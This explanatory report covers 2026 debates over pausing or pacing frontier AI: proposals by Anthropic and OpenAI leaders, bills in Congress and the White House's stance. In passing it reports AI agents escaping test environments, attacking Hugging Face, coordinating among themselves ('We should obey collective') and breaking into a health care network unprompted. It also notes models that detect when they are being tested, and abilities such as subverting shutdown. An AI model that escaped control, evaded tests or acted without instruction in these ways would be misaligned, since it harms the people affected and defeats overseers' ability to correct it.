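Rodriguez argues that every week one company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers. The companies may all want a general slowdown and still refuse to go first. In 2025 OpenAI updated its safety framework to say it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections.

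Company leaders describe the same pressure. The Business Times quotes Amodei calling a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Altman and Brockman complain that OpenAI makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other labs apply comparable standards. Anthropic and OpenAI both slowed some of their work in 2026, so a company can act alone, but it is harder to continue once the delay starts to hurt the company.

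Amodei also believes that competition can improve safety, which he calls a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few do, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this works better for a company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is also drawing its rivals into a race to superintelligence, which he thinks is a bad result if the "top" is still inadequate.

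In their July letter, AI company employees addressed the coordination problem by asking for tools that would make pacing possible later. Companies and countries are unlikely to honour an agreement if they cannot tell whether others are cheating, and ways to check take time to develop. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz described a debate in August over when pacing would be wise and whether to prepare for it at all. He wrote that many people became far more alarmed as they learned more about the Hugging Face attack.

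Amodei's September plan also begins with checks on the companies. Every frontier company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators could then see whether the company follows its own safety rules, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. He compares them to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff. Chan and colleagues make a similar comparison to the inspectors stationed at American nuclear plants.

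In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Amodei says some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need government support, since competition law restricts what rivals may agree on. In the third step, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The steps need not happen strictly in order.

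Amodei doesn't want companies to wait for legislation. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello. In September he proposed that companies set voluntary standards while lawmakers work.

He also wants to keep China behind while asking it to cooperate. He supports restrictions on chip exports and stronger protection against the theft of models. In November he backed three bills that would tighten the tracking of Nvidia chips sold abroad, restrict China's purchases of chipmaking equipment, and ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. A larger American lead would make it safer for American companies to slow down. But it would also give Chinese leaders reason to suspect that the slowdown is meant to keep them behind, and he needs their agreement for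 the third step.

Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk all endorsed the September essay, though they may have had different things in mind. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thought research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little to limit companies' use of unreleased models to build successors.

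### Amodei's proposals of 30 November

The second essay turns the September plan into five principles for a federal law covering companies at or near the frontier (Mynavi News, *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*, 2026).

| Principle | What the law would require or allow |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess the risks before general release, and also when they start training a new frontier model and when they start using it internally. They disclose serious incidents publicly. |
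| Testing and auditing | A government agency or licensed third party tests models and audits companies. If the risk is unacceptable, the authorities can block release, training or internal use through a clear procedure. |
| Embedded evaluators | Independent evaluators get access similar to an employee's, so that they can verify safety measures. |
| Speed limit on recursive self-improvement | Companies wait about 60 to 90 days before using a substantially more capable frontier model to improve the next generation. The responsible agency can extend the wait. |
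| Pacing the frontier | Models that reach a given capability level must meet matching safety and security standards. If they do not, the authorities can stop training or deployment. |

The tests would focus on biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Amodei wants the federal law to set a minimum and let states go further in most areas. Companies would remain liable for harm caused by their negligence, even if they complied with the new rules.

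The waiting period is the most unusual of the five. It targets the feedback loop that Chan and colleagues describe, and would give researchers time to study a new model before the company uses it to develop the next one. But the company could keep using its previous model for that work, so the wait would remove only the extra help the new model provides.

Anthropic's voluntary measures are weaker than the proposed law. Its 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the minimum Amodei recommends for everyone. During that wait, the company can still use a new model for safety and security research if it judges the model safe to use internally. Anthropic is also delaying its next model's pretraining by at least six weeks, but smaller research runs continue during the delay.

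Anthropic has used some of the time to work on safety and security. It moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, began moving more than 100 others, and now requires its most sensitive models to run on computers with tightly restricted access. The Straits Times reports that the company also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Most of this work protects models from theft or misuse, and does less to address the possibility that a well-guarded model has goals its developers did not intend.

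### OpenAI's case for a limit

Amodei wants to slow down until safeguards catch up. Altman and Brockman argue for limits even if safeguards do catch up. Even a perfectly aligned AI, they write, might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. They want to limit how far superintelligence can exceed people. Those limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable.

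In the near term, their main test for letting a company pass the first threshold would be whether people can still monitor its models. Altman thinks society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), he admitted that this was "not a natural position for me to be excited about".

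A limit is hard to set without a good way to measure intelligence. OpenAI favours perplexity, used alongside other tests. Diario TI reports that Pachocki, who proposed this on 22 November, acknowledged that perplexity is difficult to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore make a model much better at solving problems without changing its perplexity score. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's figures, because they come from its internal code. Amodei nevertheless welcomed the metric as a step towards a shared measure.

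### Would stopping be better than slowing?

Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons. He believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that companies could not build it safely.

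Only the first reason depends on what other countries do. If every country stopped and could verify that the others had, no authoritarian state could get ahead, but the other two reasons would still count against a pause. So Mowshowitz's question about a pause that everybody joined needs an answer. He also thinks the American lead is large enough to make the first objection manageable. And he sees no explanation of why Amodei believes Anthropic can build the technology safely, or would notice in time if it couldn't.

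The 2025 statement on superintelligence, which Stuart Russell, Hinton and Bengio all signed, calls for a ban until developers show that the work is safe. Amodei would let the work continue unless a test or an audit revealed an unacceptable risk. The choice between these defaults matters most when the evidence is unclear, as it is in Rodriguez's account of the Astra tests.

Hinton and Bengio later put their names to Chan and colleagues' paper alongside senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic. The positions are compatible because a government would need much the same reporting, monitoring and power to shut down experiments whether it wanted to slow or stop AI development.

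Most of these proposals would not take away the AI people already use, although some people fear that a pause would. Rodriguez points out that if companies stopped building more powerful models tomorrow, people could still use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini exactly as they do today. Society would give up the benefits of future models for as long as the pause lasted. That loss could be large, and Amodei feels it personally because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

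Mowshowitz also doubts that Amodei's measures would constrain a company that wanted to evade them. He supports risk assessments but thinks any laboratory could game them, and he says Anthropic has already written one safety document to satisfy a California law and another that it actually follows. He praises the promise to admit evaluators but reports that laboratories have not given them full access like that of employees, partly to protect their intellectual property. This is a serious problem for Amodei's plan, which relies on those evaluators to verify everything else. Even with the power to block a model, officials would need a way to find out when to use it.

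### Anthropic's motives

Some critics accuse Anthropic of lying, but Dave Karpf, who has long written about technology executives' manifestos, accepts for the sake of argument that Amodei is sincere. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse but points out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares. He objects to letting the industry police itself.

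By November, Amodei agreed with much of this. He wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, and he asked for a law. They may still disagree about what should happen until one passes, since Amodei wants companies to agree on standards among themselves.

Tech Trenches takes a harsher view. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first essay and two more models ten days before its share sale, so its commercial products arrived on schedule while it delayed a training run that outsiders could not see. The 14-day rule also exempts safety research, and Anthropic decides which research counts. Even an honest company would find it hard to draw that line, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it more useful.

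The November proposals include measures that count against the claim that they are simply a bid for protection from competitors. A company seeking light and predictable rules would usually want federal law to override state law and compliance to shield it from lawsuits. Amodei opposes both, and he would let officials block Anthropic's own models. But a large company can afford audits more easily than a small one trying to reach the frontier, and Anthropic would benefit if customers came to see it as the careful choice. The proposals could serve Anthropic's interests and still be good policy, so knowing Amodei's motives isn't enough to judge them.

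### Researchers who reject the premise

Some researchers think both sides of the debate misjudge how AI will affect the world. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI resembles electricity or the internet. They say it may transform society, but over decades, because inventing a method, turning it into a product and getting people to adopt it happen at different speeds. They consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent. They expect people and organisations to remain in control, with more and more human work consisting of controlling AI.

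If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a fivefold or tenfold acceleration inside laboratories would not produce an equal acceleration in hospitals, factories or armies, so society would have more time to respond than Chan and colleagues fear. They also think that drastic measures designed for uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. They would rather reduce uncertainty and make society better able to withstand accidents and misuse, whatever their source.

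Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt forecasts of sudden economic change, but it is less reassuring about loss of control. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test, before any business had adopted them. An AI system with internet access can cause harm before society has reorganised around it. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that better security would have contained those agents, and that this is the kind of ordinary precaution they recommend.

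The two sides agree on more than their forecasts suggest. Requiring companies to report incidents and disclose how much of their research AI does would reduce uncertainty, as Narayanan and Kapoor want, and provide the early warning that Chan and colleagues want. Requiring a licence to train a model, or banning companies from building one, is much harder to justify to someone who thinks superintelligence is a confused idea.

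### How many experts want to slow down?

Letters and essays come from people who chose to sign or write them, so they cannot show what AI researchers in general think. The 1,134 employees who signed a letter in July work at four companies and asked only for preparation. Struckman and Kupiec's interviews with signatories of the 2023 letter show why some people signed, but not how many of their colleagues would have refused.

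For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The respondents disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. They answered in late 2023, when Amodei thought slowing down made little sense and AI agents had not yet attacked anyone's computers.

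## How have members of the US Congress framed a pause?

### Two opposite moratoriums

In the 2025 congressional debate, an AI moratorium meant a halt to regulation. That May, the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years. Supporters said that fifty different sets of rules would slow American companies and help China. Opponents answered that Congress had passed no comparable federal law, so state laws were the only protection people had. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. Trump called for a similar ban again that autumn, but Congress had not acted by late December, according to Bowden's *Bernie Sanders calls for pause in AI development*.

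The moratorium that the Senate voted on in 2025 would have stopped states from regulating AI while companies kept building. Less than nine months after that vote, Sanders introduced a moratorium with the opposite purpose, which would stop companies from building data centres until Congress regulated AI. A voter who heard only that a senator supported "an AI moratorium" would not know which kind.

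| Measure | What would stop | What could continue | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium on state laws, 2025 | State enforcement of most AI laws | AI development | Ten years passing |
| Data centre moratorium, March 2026 | Building and upgrading AI data centres | Training and selling models on existing computers | New laws on safety, workers and communities |
| Pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Training or changing the largest models, and releasing new ones | Use of models already released | A fully staffed federal department with safety rules in place |

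The Senate's 99 to 1 vote to remove a moratorium on state AI laws is weaker evidence of a consensus than it looks. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had negotiated a shorter moratorium with Ted Cruz, its main advocate in the Senate, but abandoned the deal because she feared it would threaten state laws protecting children and musicians. Cruz then voted to remove the moratorium too, so the 99 included senators who had wanted it. The vote was also about who may regulate AI, so senators did not have to take a position on whether companies should develop it more slowly.

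### Sanders's early case: jobs and billionaires

Sanders first focused on workers. In a CNN interview in December 2025, he asked what people would do when they had no jobs, and doubted that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos or Peter Thiel lay awake worrying about them. He wanted to halt data centre construction so that AI would benefit "all of us, not just the 1%", as Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* reports. In February he told the Senate that the most profound technological revolution in history was beginning (Congressional Record, 2026).

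His data centre bill of March 2026 opens with ten findings about the consequences of unchecked AI. Six are about jobs, and most of those are predictions by business leaders that AI will replace workers. The text published by the U.S. Senate gives the personal fortunes of five of the men it cites, including $826.6 billion for Musk. The risk of extinction appears in the ninth finding, which quotes Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will "wipe us out".

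The conditions for lifting the moratorium have the same emphasis. Congress would have to prevent job losses, and new data centres would have to create union jobs, operate without government subsidies, and win the approval of the communities around them.

In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, an announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, Sanders and his House partner, the New York Democrat Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, described the bill as "a reasonable pause to the development of AI" to keep humanity safe. This overstates the bill, which would stop data center construction but not AI training, although companies short of computing power would develop AI more slowly.

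Sanders also cited support that was more conditional than his bill. The bill's findings quote Demis Hassabis as willing to back a pause if other companies and countries paused too, and Dario Amodei as in favour of trying to slow down on similar terms. The bill could bind only builders in the United States, so Sanders tried to reach other countries by requiring the Commerce Department to block shipments of chips and computers for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws. Few countries, if any, require everything on his list, so the ban would cover American allies as well as China. It would deprive foreign developers of American hardware, but might push them to buy elsewhere or build their own.

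### The letter to three companies

By August 2026 Sanders had changed his main argument. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic and Meta had then reported that some of their models had also escaped control. On 10 August, Sanders (2026) wrote to Sam Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg and told them to pause AI development. The letter focused on loss of control and on news that AI had been used to create new viruses, which he feared could lead to bioweapons. It did not mention jobs, electricity or data centres.

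The letter relied mainly on quoting the companies' own promises to stop. This was effective because the three CEOs could not easily dismiss a standard their own companies had published. Stanciuc (2026), in *Bernie Sanders just told three AI CEOs to stop building*, highlighted the phrase "stand by your words".

The company promises Sanders cited were narrower than he made them sound. OpenAI had said it would halt further development at a "critical" level of capability until strong safeguards were in place, and Meta had said it would stop if it could not mitigate a critical risk. Sanders argued that AI had reached the threshold and treated that as enough to trigger the promises. The companies could reply that they were adding safeguards, and OpenAI had just slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Sanders could reasonably answer that agents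 breaking out of a test are evidence that the existing safeguards had failed. The Anthropic promise he quoted dated from 2023. By June 2026, according to Tech Trenches, the company was pledging to slow down if every rival did the same.

Sanders also described the July letter from AI company employees as a call for "a pause button". The employees had asked for help building tools to pace AI later, arguing that no laboratory could realistically slow down alone. Stanciuc points out that this reasoning weakens the case for demanding that companies stop voluntarily. Sanders wrote to three companies but not to Google or xAI, which would have been free to continue. A law would solve that problem within the United States, and he ended his letter by warning that the Senate would act if the companies did not.

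### From brakes to an emergency

Sanders and Casar announced their superintelligence bill on 3 September. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes messages between OpenAI's agents, including "We should obey collective", and criticizes the company for taking nearly two weeks to discover the breach. Casar said that cutting-edge AI was less regulated than the average food truck.

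Amodei published his essay on pacing nine days later. Sanders rejected that approach when he introduced the bill on 23 September. In a statement that Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, he said that someone racing towards a cliff does not just ease off the gas but should "hit the brakes". The metaphor works only if everyone knows where the cliff is. Amodei's case for pacing depends on the belief that there is still time to study the models and make them safe.

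On 2 December Sanders told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency". He was giving his opinion and asking Congress to act on it. Only a president can formally declare a national emergency, though some headlines said Sanders had done so. He again raised jobs, along with privacy, children's well-being and democracy, but Yeni Şafak's *Sanders calls artificial intelligence ‘a national emergency’ in Senate speech* reports that his greatest concern was now the future of the human race. He cited local votes against data centres as a sign that the public was ahead of Congress. He also said he was "not a Luddite" and that AI could help medicine and research.

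| Argument | Data centre bill, March | Letter, August | Superintelligence bill release, 23 September | Senate speech, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will destroy jobs | Main argument | Absent | Absent | Present |
| Billionaires hold too much power | Present | Absent | Present | Present |
| Data centres burden communities | Present | Absent | Absent | Present, as public opposition |
| AI could escape control or kill everyone | Present | Main argument | Main argument | Main argument |
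| AI systems have already gone rogue | Absent | Present | Present | Present |

The table shows that Sanders changed his emphasis without changing his basic views. He cited Hinton's extinction estimate in March and again in December. Incidents between those dates allowed him to present loss of control as something that had begun. He still wanted to share the wealth, and put that aim into a separate bill, which Tom's Hardware describes as giving the public half of American AI firms and paying every American a $1,000 dividend.

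Some of the incidents in the December speech support a pause better than others. Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders cited an OpenAI agent's intrusion into Australia's health care system and the British prime minister's statement that AI-assisted cyberattacks had surged in November. An agent that breaks into a hospital network without instructions is an example of lost control, but in an AI-assisted attack, a person chooses the target and uses AI as a tool. A pause on training would do little to stop that person, who can keep using existing models.

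He also compared AI with ordinary products, saying that there would be an uproar if a toy killed children and that health officials would close a restaurant that made its customers sick. Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) quotes both examples. They make regulation sound routine, and they fit a temporary pause well because a restaurant can reopen after it passes inspection. They don't fit a permanent ban, for which Sanders and Casar compare AI with nuclear weapons.

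### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The bill, H.R. 10538 in the House and S. 5493 in the Senate, has a temporary part and a permanent part.

Sanders and Casar's pause has a threshold of 10²⁵ training operations. The European Union's AI Act uses the same figure to identify models that may pose systemic risks, and outside researchers have estimated that OpenAI used about twice as much to train GPT-4. The threshold is therefore close to that of the 2023 letter, which called for a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Far more models exceed it now, so the pause would restrict far more of the industry than it would have in 2023.

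The pause would also ban fine-tuning (further training that adjusts a finished model's behaviour) of covered systems. Companies fine-tune models to make them safer as well as more capable. Taken literally, the rule The Standard describes would stop a company from retraining a released model to correct a dangerous flaw. To avoid this, legislators would need to add an exception for safety fixes and decide who judges what qualifies.

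It could take a long time to fully staff a Department of Artificial Intelligence and put safety rules in place. The Department of Homeland Security absorbed most of its 22 agencies within four months of Congress creating it in November 2002, but those agencies already had employees and rules. An AI department would have to recruit specialists whom AI companies also want to hire. The Senate also has to confirm cabinet secretaries, so senators who wanted a longer pause might get one by delaying appointments.

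The department, advised by scientists, would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycles and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert a shutdown command. The Los Angeles Times reports that after the pause, companies would need federal approval to deploy an advanced system. This licensing requirement would be permanent and may matter more in the long run than the pause.

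The ban would cover a system that either outperforms people in most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. A narrow program that could design a catastrophic virus might qualify under the second criterion even if it were worse than people at most other tasks.

Inspectors would have trouble applying either description before a system exists, because developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it. The bill partly addresses this problem by also restricting systems that could help create superintelligence. Casar told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams. He said in his statement that it would immediately halt AI's capacity to develop new AI in place of people. Amodei's proposed waiting period would only delay the use of new models to develop AI.

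**The penalties** include a prison term of up to 20 years for individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions. The sponsors defend this term as similar to the existing one for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Others could lose the right to work in the industry for ten years. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business.

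The sponsors would also commit the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls to stop anyone, anywhere, from building superintelligence. This is their answer to the objection that China would keep developing AI. But the American pause would start whether or not anyone else agreed to one.

Several AI company employees endorsed the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, thought superintelligence might turn out very well or very badly and objected to taking that gamble. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, said an existential catastrophe was the most likely result of the current path. Their support helps Sanders answer the charge that only people who dislike technology want to stop it.

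### A Republican bill that tests before it stops anything

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had already proposed federal controls with superintelligence in mind. He introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, on 29 September 2025, almost a year before the Sanders bill and ten months before the attack on Hugging Face.

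Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would require the Department of Energy to set up a testing programme within 90 days. Officials would attack advanced models as skilled hackers would, report the risks to developers and work out how to contain a dangerous system. They would also help Congress assess superintelligence, loss of human oversight and threats to human existence. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day, according to Congress Docket. The bill applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the Sanders threshold, so it would cover fewer models.

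The Hawley bill would let companies continue to train models while officials tested them and gathered evidence for stricter rules, whereas the Sanders bill would stop the largest training runs before officials wrote the rules. A senator who was unsure how dangerous AI is could support Hawley's bill as a way to find out, but supporting Sanders's bill requires believing that the danger is already great enough to justify stopping those runs.

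Hawley's approach also has a weakness that Sanders's avoids. Some models can detect that they are being tested, so a good result may be weak evidence of safety, yet a company could rely on it to keep building more powerful systems.

### How other members describe the problem

Members who are less committed to a pause tend to frame the problem as keeping the United States ahead in AI. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. He said it would promote innovation, protect Americans from emerging risks and ensure that the United States "continues to lead the world in AI", according to ArcaMax. In this mild version of the race frame, AI has risks, but rules must serve American leadership, so anyone who proposes a pause has to show that the country would stay ahead.

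Many Democrats have framed the problem as Congress's failure to act. On 14 September a group of them asked Speaker Mike Johnson, the Republican who controlled the House schedule, to delay a recess that would run until early November and to keep members in Washington until they had passed AI safeguards. In a statement quoted by CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*, they wrote that reasonable people could disagree about how to regulate AI, but not about "the imperative for Congress to act". The statement put pressure on Johnson, but members could sign it without choosing between a pause, a testing programme and a reporting rule.

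Other lawmakers wanted to make AI companies liable for the harm they cause. Common Dreams' *'Hit the Brakes'* (2026) reported calls for liability laws and a ban on superintelligence on the day Amodei published his September essay. Liability treats AI as a product whose makers should pay when it injures someone. It gives companies a reason to be careful without requiring officials to decide which models are safe, and it works best for harms that are common, provable and small enough for the company to pay for. It is a poor remedy for human extinction, the disaster Sanders fears most, because it depends on survivors bringing claims.

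Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, cited China as a reason for regulation. On 3 December the committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about a security matter that had raised fears of advanced chips reaching China. Warren said the case showed why he "cannot be trusted" and why Congress had to pass laws to protect the country. She and Obernolte both want to keep the United States ahead of China, but he would help American companies innovate, while she would control what they do.

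### Is the split partisan?

Some members of both parties support regulating AI in general. Hawley works with Blumenthal, and ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that ten House members from both parties asked their leaders in early September to speed up AI oversight bills. Like Sanders, they cited agents that had escaped from test environments. Later that month, McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found broader willingness in Congress to regulate AI but no quick way to do it.

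Support for a pause is much narrower. The best-known sponsors of the September bill are Sanders; Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus; and Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that some Republicans have joined Democrats on proposals to slow AI down. But the leading proposals it lists are safety standards, independent evaluation, incident reporting, transparency rules and a "kill switch" that would let companies stop their own systems, none of which would halt development in general.

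A pause therefore seems to divide Democrats from one another as well as from Republicans. Most of the evidence comes from sponsorships and public statements, which show what the most interested members think. Sanders's bills went to committee, so no recorded vote shows what the others would do. The 2025 vote on state laws does not show this either, because a Republican may want Missouri or Tennessee to be free to regulate AI and still oppose any federal limit on training it.

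Party still strongly affects what Congress can pass. Republicans led both chambers in 2025 and 2026 and, according to the Associated Press, mostly focused on supporting innovation. A Republican who favours restrictions must also oppose Trump, who resists anything that might hinder the industry.

### After the midterms

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November 2026 and will take control in January. Sanders and Casar had already said that their bill should be a top priority if that happened. The day after the election, Ansari wrote that a pause, regulation and a ban on superintelligence should be at the top of the Democratic agenda "on day 1". She sits on a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee, which received the bill in September, so she may have some influence over the bill there. The Senate version, Sanders's data centre bill and Hawley's testing bill all went to the Commerce Committee,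 of which Sanders is not a member.

All bills expire when a Congress ends. Sanders plans to reintroduce his in the new session, with the same two parts.

He will need more than a Democratic majority. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, which lets a minority block a vote. Trump could then veto the bill, and Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member voted. Any AI bill would need many Republican votes to reach that threshold, and some Democrats would probably oppose a pause.

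Democrats also have yet to agree on which ideas belong in a final bill, or whether to create a new Senate committee for AI. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggests that they look for common ground with the legislative framework the White House published in March 2026. The framework called on Congress to protect children, hold down electricity costs, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach Americans to use AI. A law built on those five aims might pass, but it would not limit how capable models become. The aims overlap most clearly with Sanders's on electricity costs, which he addressed in his March bill but left out of the one he now wants to pass.

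Campaigners are trying to make a halt to frontier AI development easier to support. In early December, Irreplaceable launched a seven-figure campaign for one, modelled on the 1980s movement to freeze nuclear arsenals. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, argues that a pause would give a slow Congress enough time to write good laws. Congress would then have to pass the pause, the most contested measure, before it wrote those laws.

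Nat Purser, who works on policy at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a group that favours compulsory audits, is more hopeful about an ordinary federal law. She sees "real dealmaking potential" because the public is more engaged and several states have passed AI laws. Lawmakers still disagree about whether a federal law should override the state ones. The proposed 2025 moratorium on state AI laws failed over that dispute. It would have given companies relief from those laws and required almost nothing from them in return. A Democratic majority in both chambers could offer the same relief in exchange for audits and incident reports, if it can persuade its own members to give up the state laws.

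## How have the White House and federal agencies framed the calls?

President Trump could veto a pause, and his administration has treated AI as a race with China since its first weeks. In September 2026, Trump called the alarm about AI a hoax. His officials have nevertheless temporarily blocked two AI models, begun investigating the leading companies and persuaded those companies to sign a safety accord.

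### From Paris to "whoever wins AI, wins"

Vice President JD Vance set out the administration's view at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025. He said he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. He warned that heavy regulation could kill a young industry, and he advised governments to be wary when a large, established company asks for safety rules, because the rules might mainly benefit that company. The administration was already using both the race frame and the regulatory-capture frame nineteen months before Amodei published his essay on pacing.

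*Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) describes how Trump revoked Joe Biden's order on AI oversight and told his agencies to plan for lasting American dominance. The White House published the resulting plan, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, in July 2025. It compares AI to the space race and recommends fewer regulations and quicker permits for data centres. It also recommends research into interpreting and controlling AI systems, and government testing of frontier models for national security risks. Researchers who want a slowdown would use the extra time for much the same research and testing, so they disagree with the plan mainly about whether development should wait for that work.

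Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, kept testing voluntary. Garekar writes that companies could decide whether the government would review their new models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei soon asked for compulsory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The article predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance.

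That same month the government banned Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for a couple of weeks because officials feared that people could get around the models' cybersecurity safeguards. Garekar notes that officials had to use export control law because the United States has no safety law written for AI. The ban was in effect a short pause in deployment, and it showed that the government could already stop a model, though without the clear procedure that Amodei would later ask Congress to create.

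On 13 September, shortly after Amodei published his essay, reporters at Trump's resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, asked him about slowing AI development. He answered that the United States was ahead of China, that he wanted to keep it that way, and that "whoever wins AI, wins". *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, which build most of the frontier models in that race, had just backed a slowdown.

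The slogan does not define winning. If it means selling the most AI, a delay of a few months could be expensive. If it means building superintelligence first, people who fear loss of control would say the winner might not be able to direct what it had built. Trump's answer also omits the size of the American lead, which Amodei's plan depends on. Amodei also wants to stay ahead of China, but he thinks the United States has enough of a lead to use some of it to make AI safer.

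### Negative forces, a hoax and a conspiracy

At Doonbeg, Trump said "We can put guardrails," then complained about "negative forces" bringing up "things that won't happen". The next day he spoke by phone to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, during a conference in Los Angeles. He called the matter "a hoax" and said robots would not take over the world. That Monday he also alleged a "SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers", while insisting that he was not downplaying the risk, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Trump insists he's not downplaying AI risk* (2026). In another post he wrote that the only safeguard the country needed was a "strong and smart (high IQ) president".

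These remarks are hard to reconcile, although someone can support guardrails and still doubt that AI will take over the world. A hoax is a deliberate deception of the public, and the July attack on Hugging Face really happened, so the word could apply at most to forecasts of worse to come. A conspiracy also requires people to plan together, yet by linking AI with data centres, Trump put Amodei, whose company depends on data centres, on the same side as residents who don't want one near their homes.

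Trump also asked when the leaders of any industry had called for regulation that, "if strongly implemented, will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Companies do sometimes ask for strict rules. Philip Morris supported the 2009 law that gave the Food and Drug Administration authority over tobacco, and its rivals complained that the law would protect Marlboro's lead. That precedent is a reason to suspect companies' motives when they ask for regulation, but it doesn't support Trump's point about bankruptcy. If the rules would ruin AI companies, their leaders are arguing against their own interests, which would normally make them more believable. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, argues instead that the rules would make those companies stronger.

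### David Sacks's argument

Sacks is a Silicon Valley investor who shaped much of the administration's AI policy. In May 2025, while still the White House "AI czar", he said on the *All-In* podcast that loss of control and widespread job loss were "legitimate things to worry about", but that there was no evidence for the level of hype. He suspected Anthropic of having an agenda. By October he was calling that agenda a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Both quotations appear in an admiring account, Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026).

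On 13 September 2026 Sacks replied to Amodei's essay on X. Together with his earlier remarks, the posts amount to this argument:

1. A company that finds its unreleased models frightening can slow down without anyone's permission.
2. It already has a selfish reason to do so, because it could face huge product-liability claims if its products enabled a damaging cyberattack.
3. It therefore needs neither an antitrust waiver nor a government approval process in order to act responsibly.
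4. An approval process would slow everyone down and make it harder for newcomers to compete with established companies.
5. The companies that ask for these things are therefore probably looking after their own interests.

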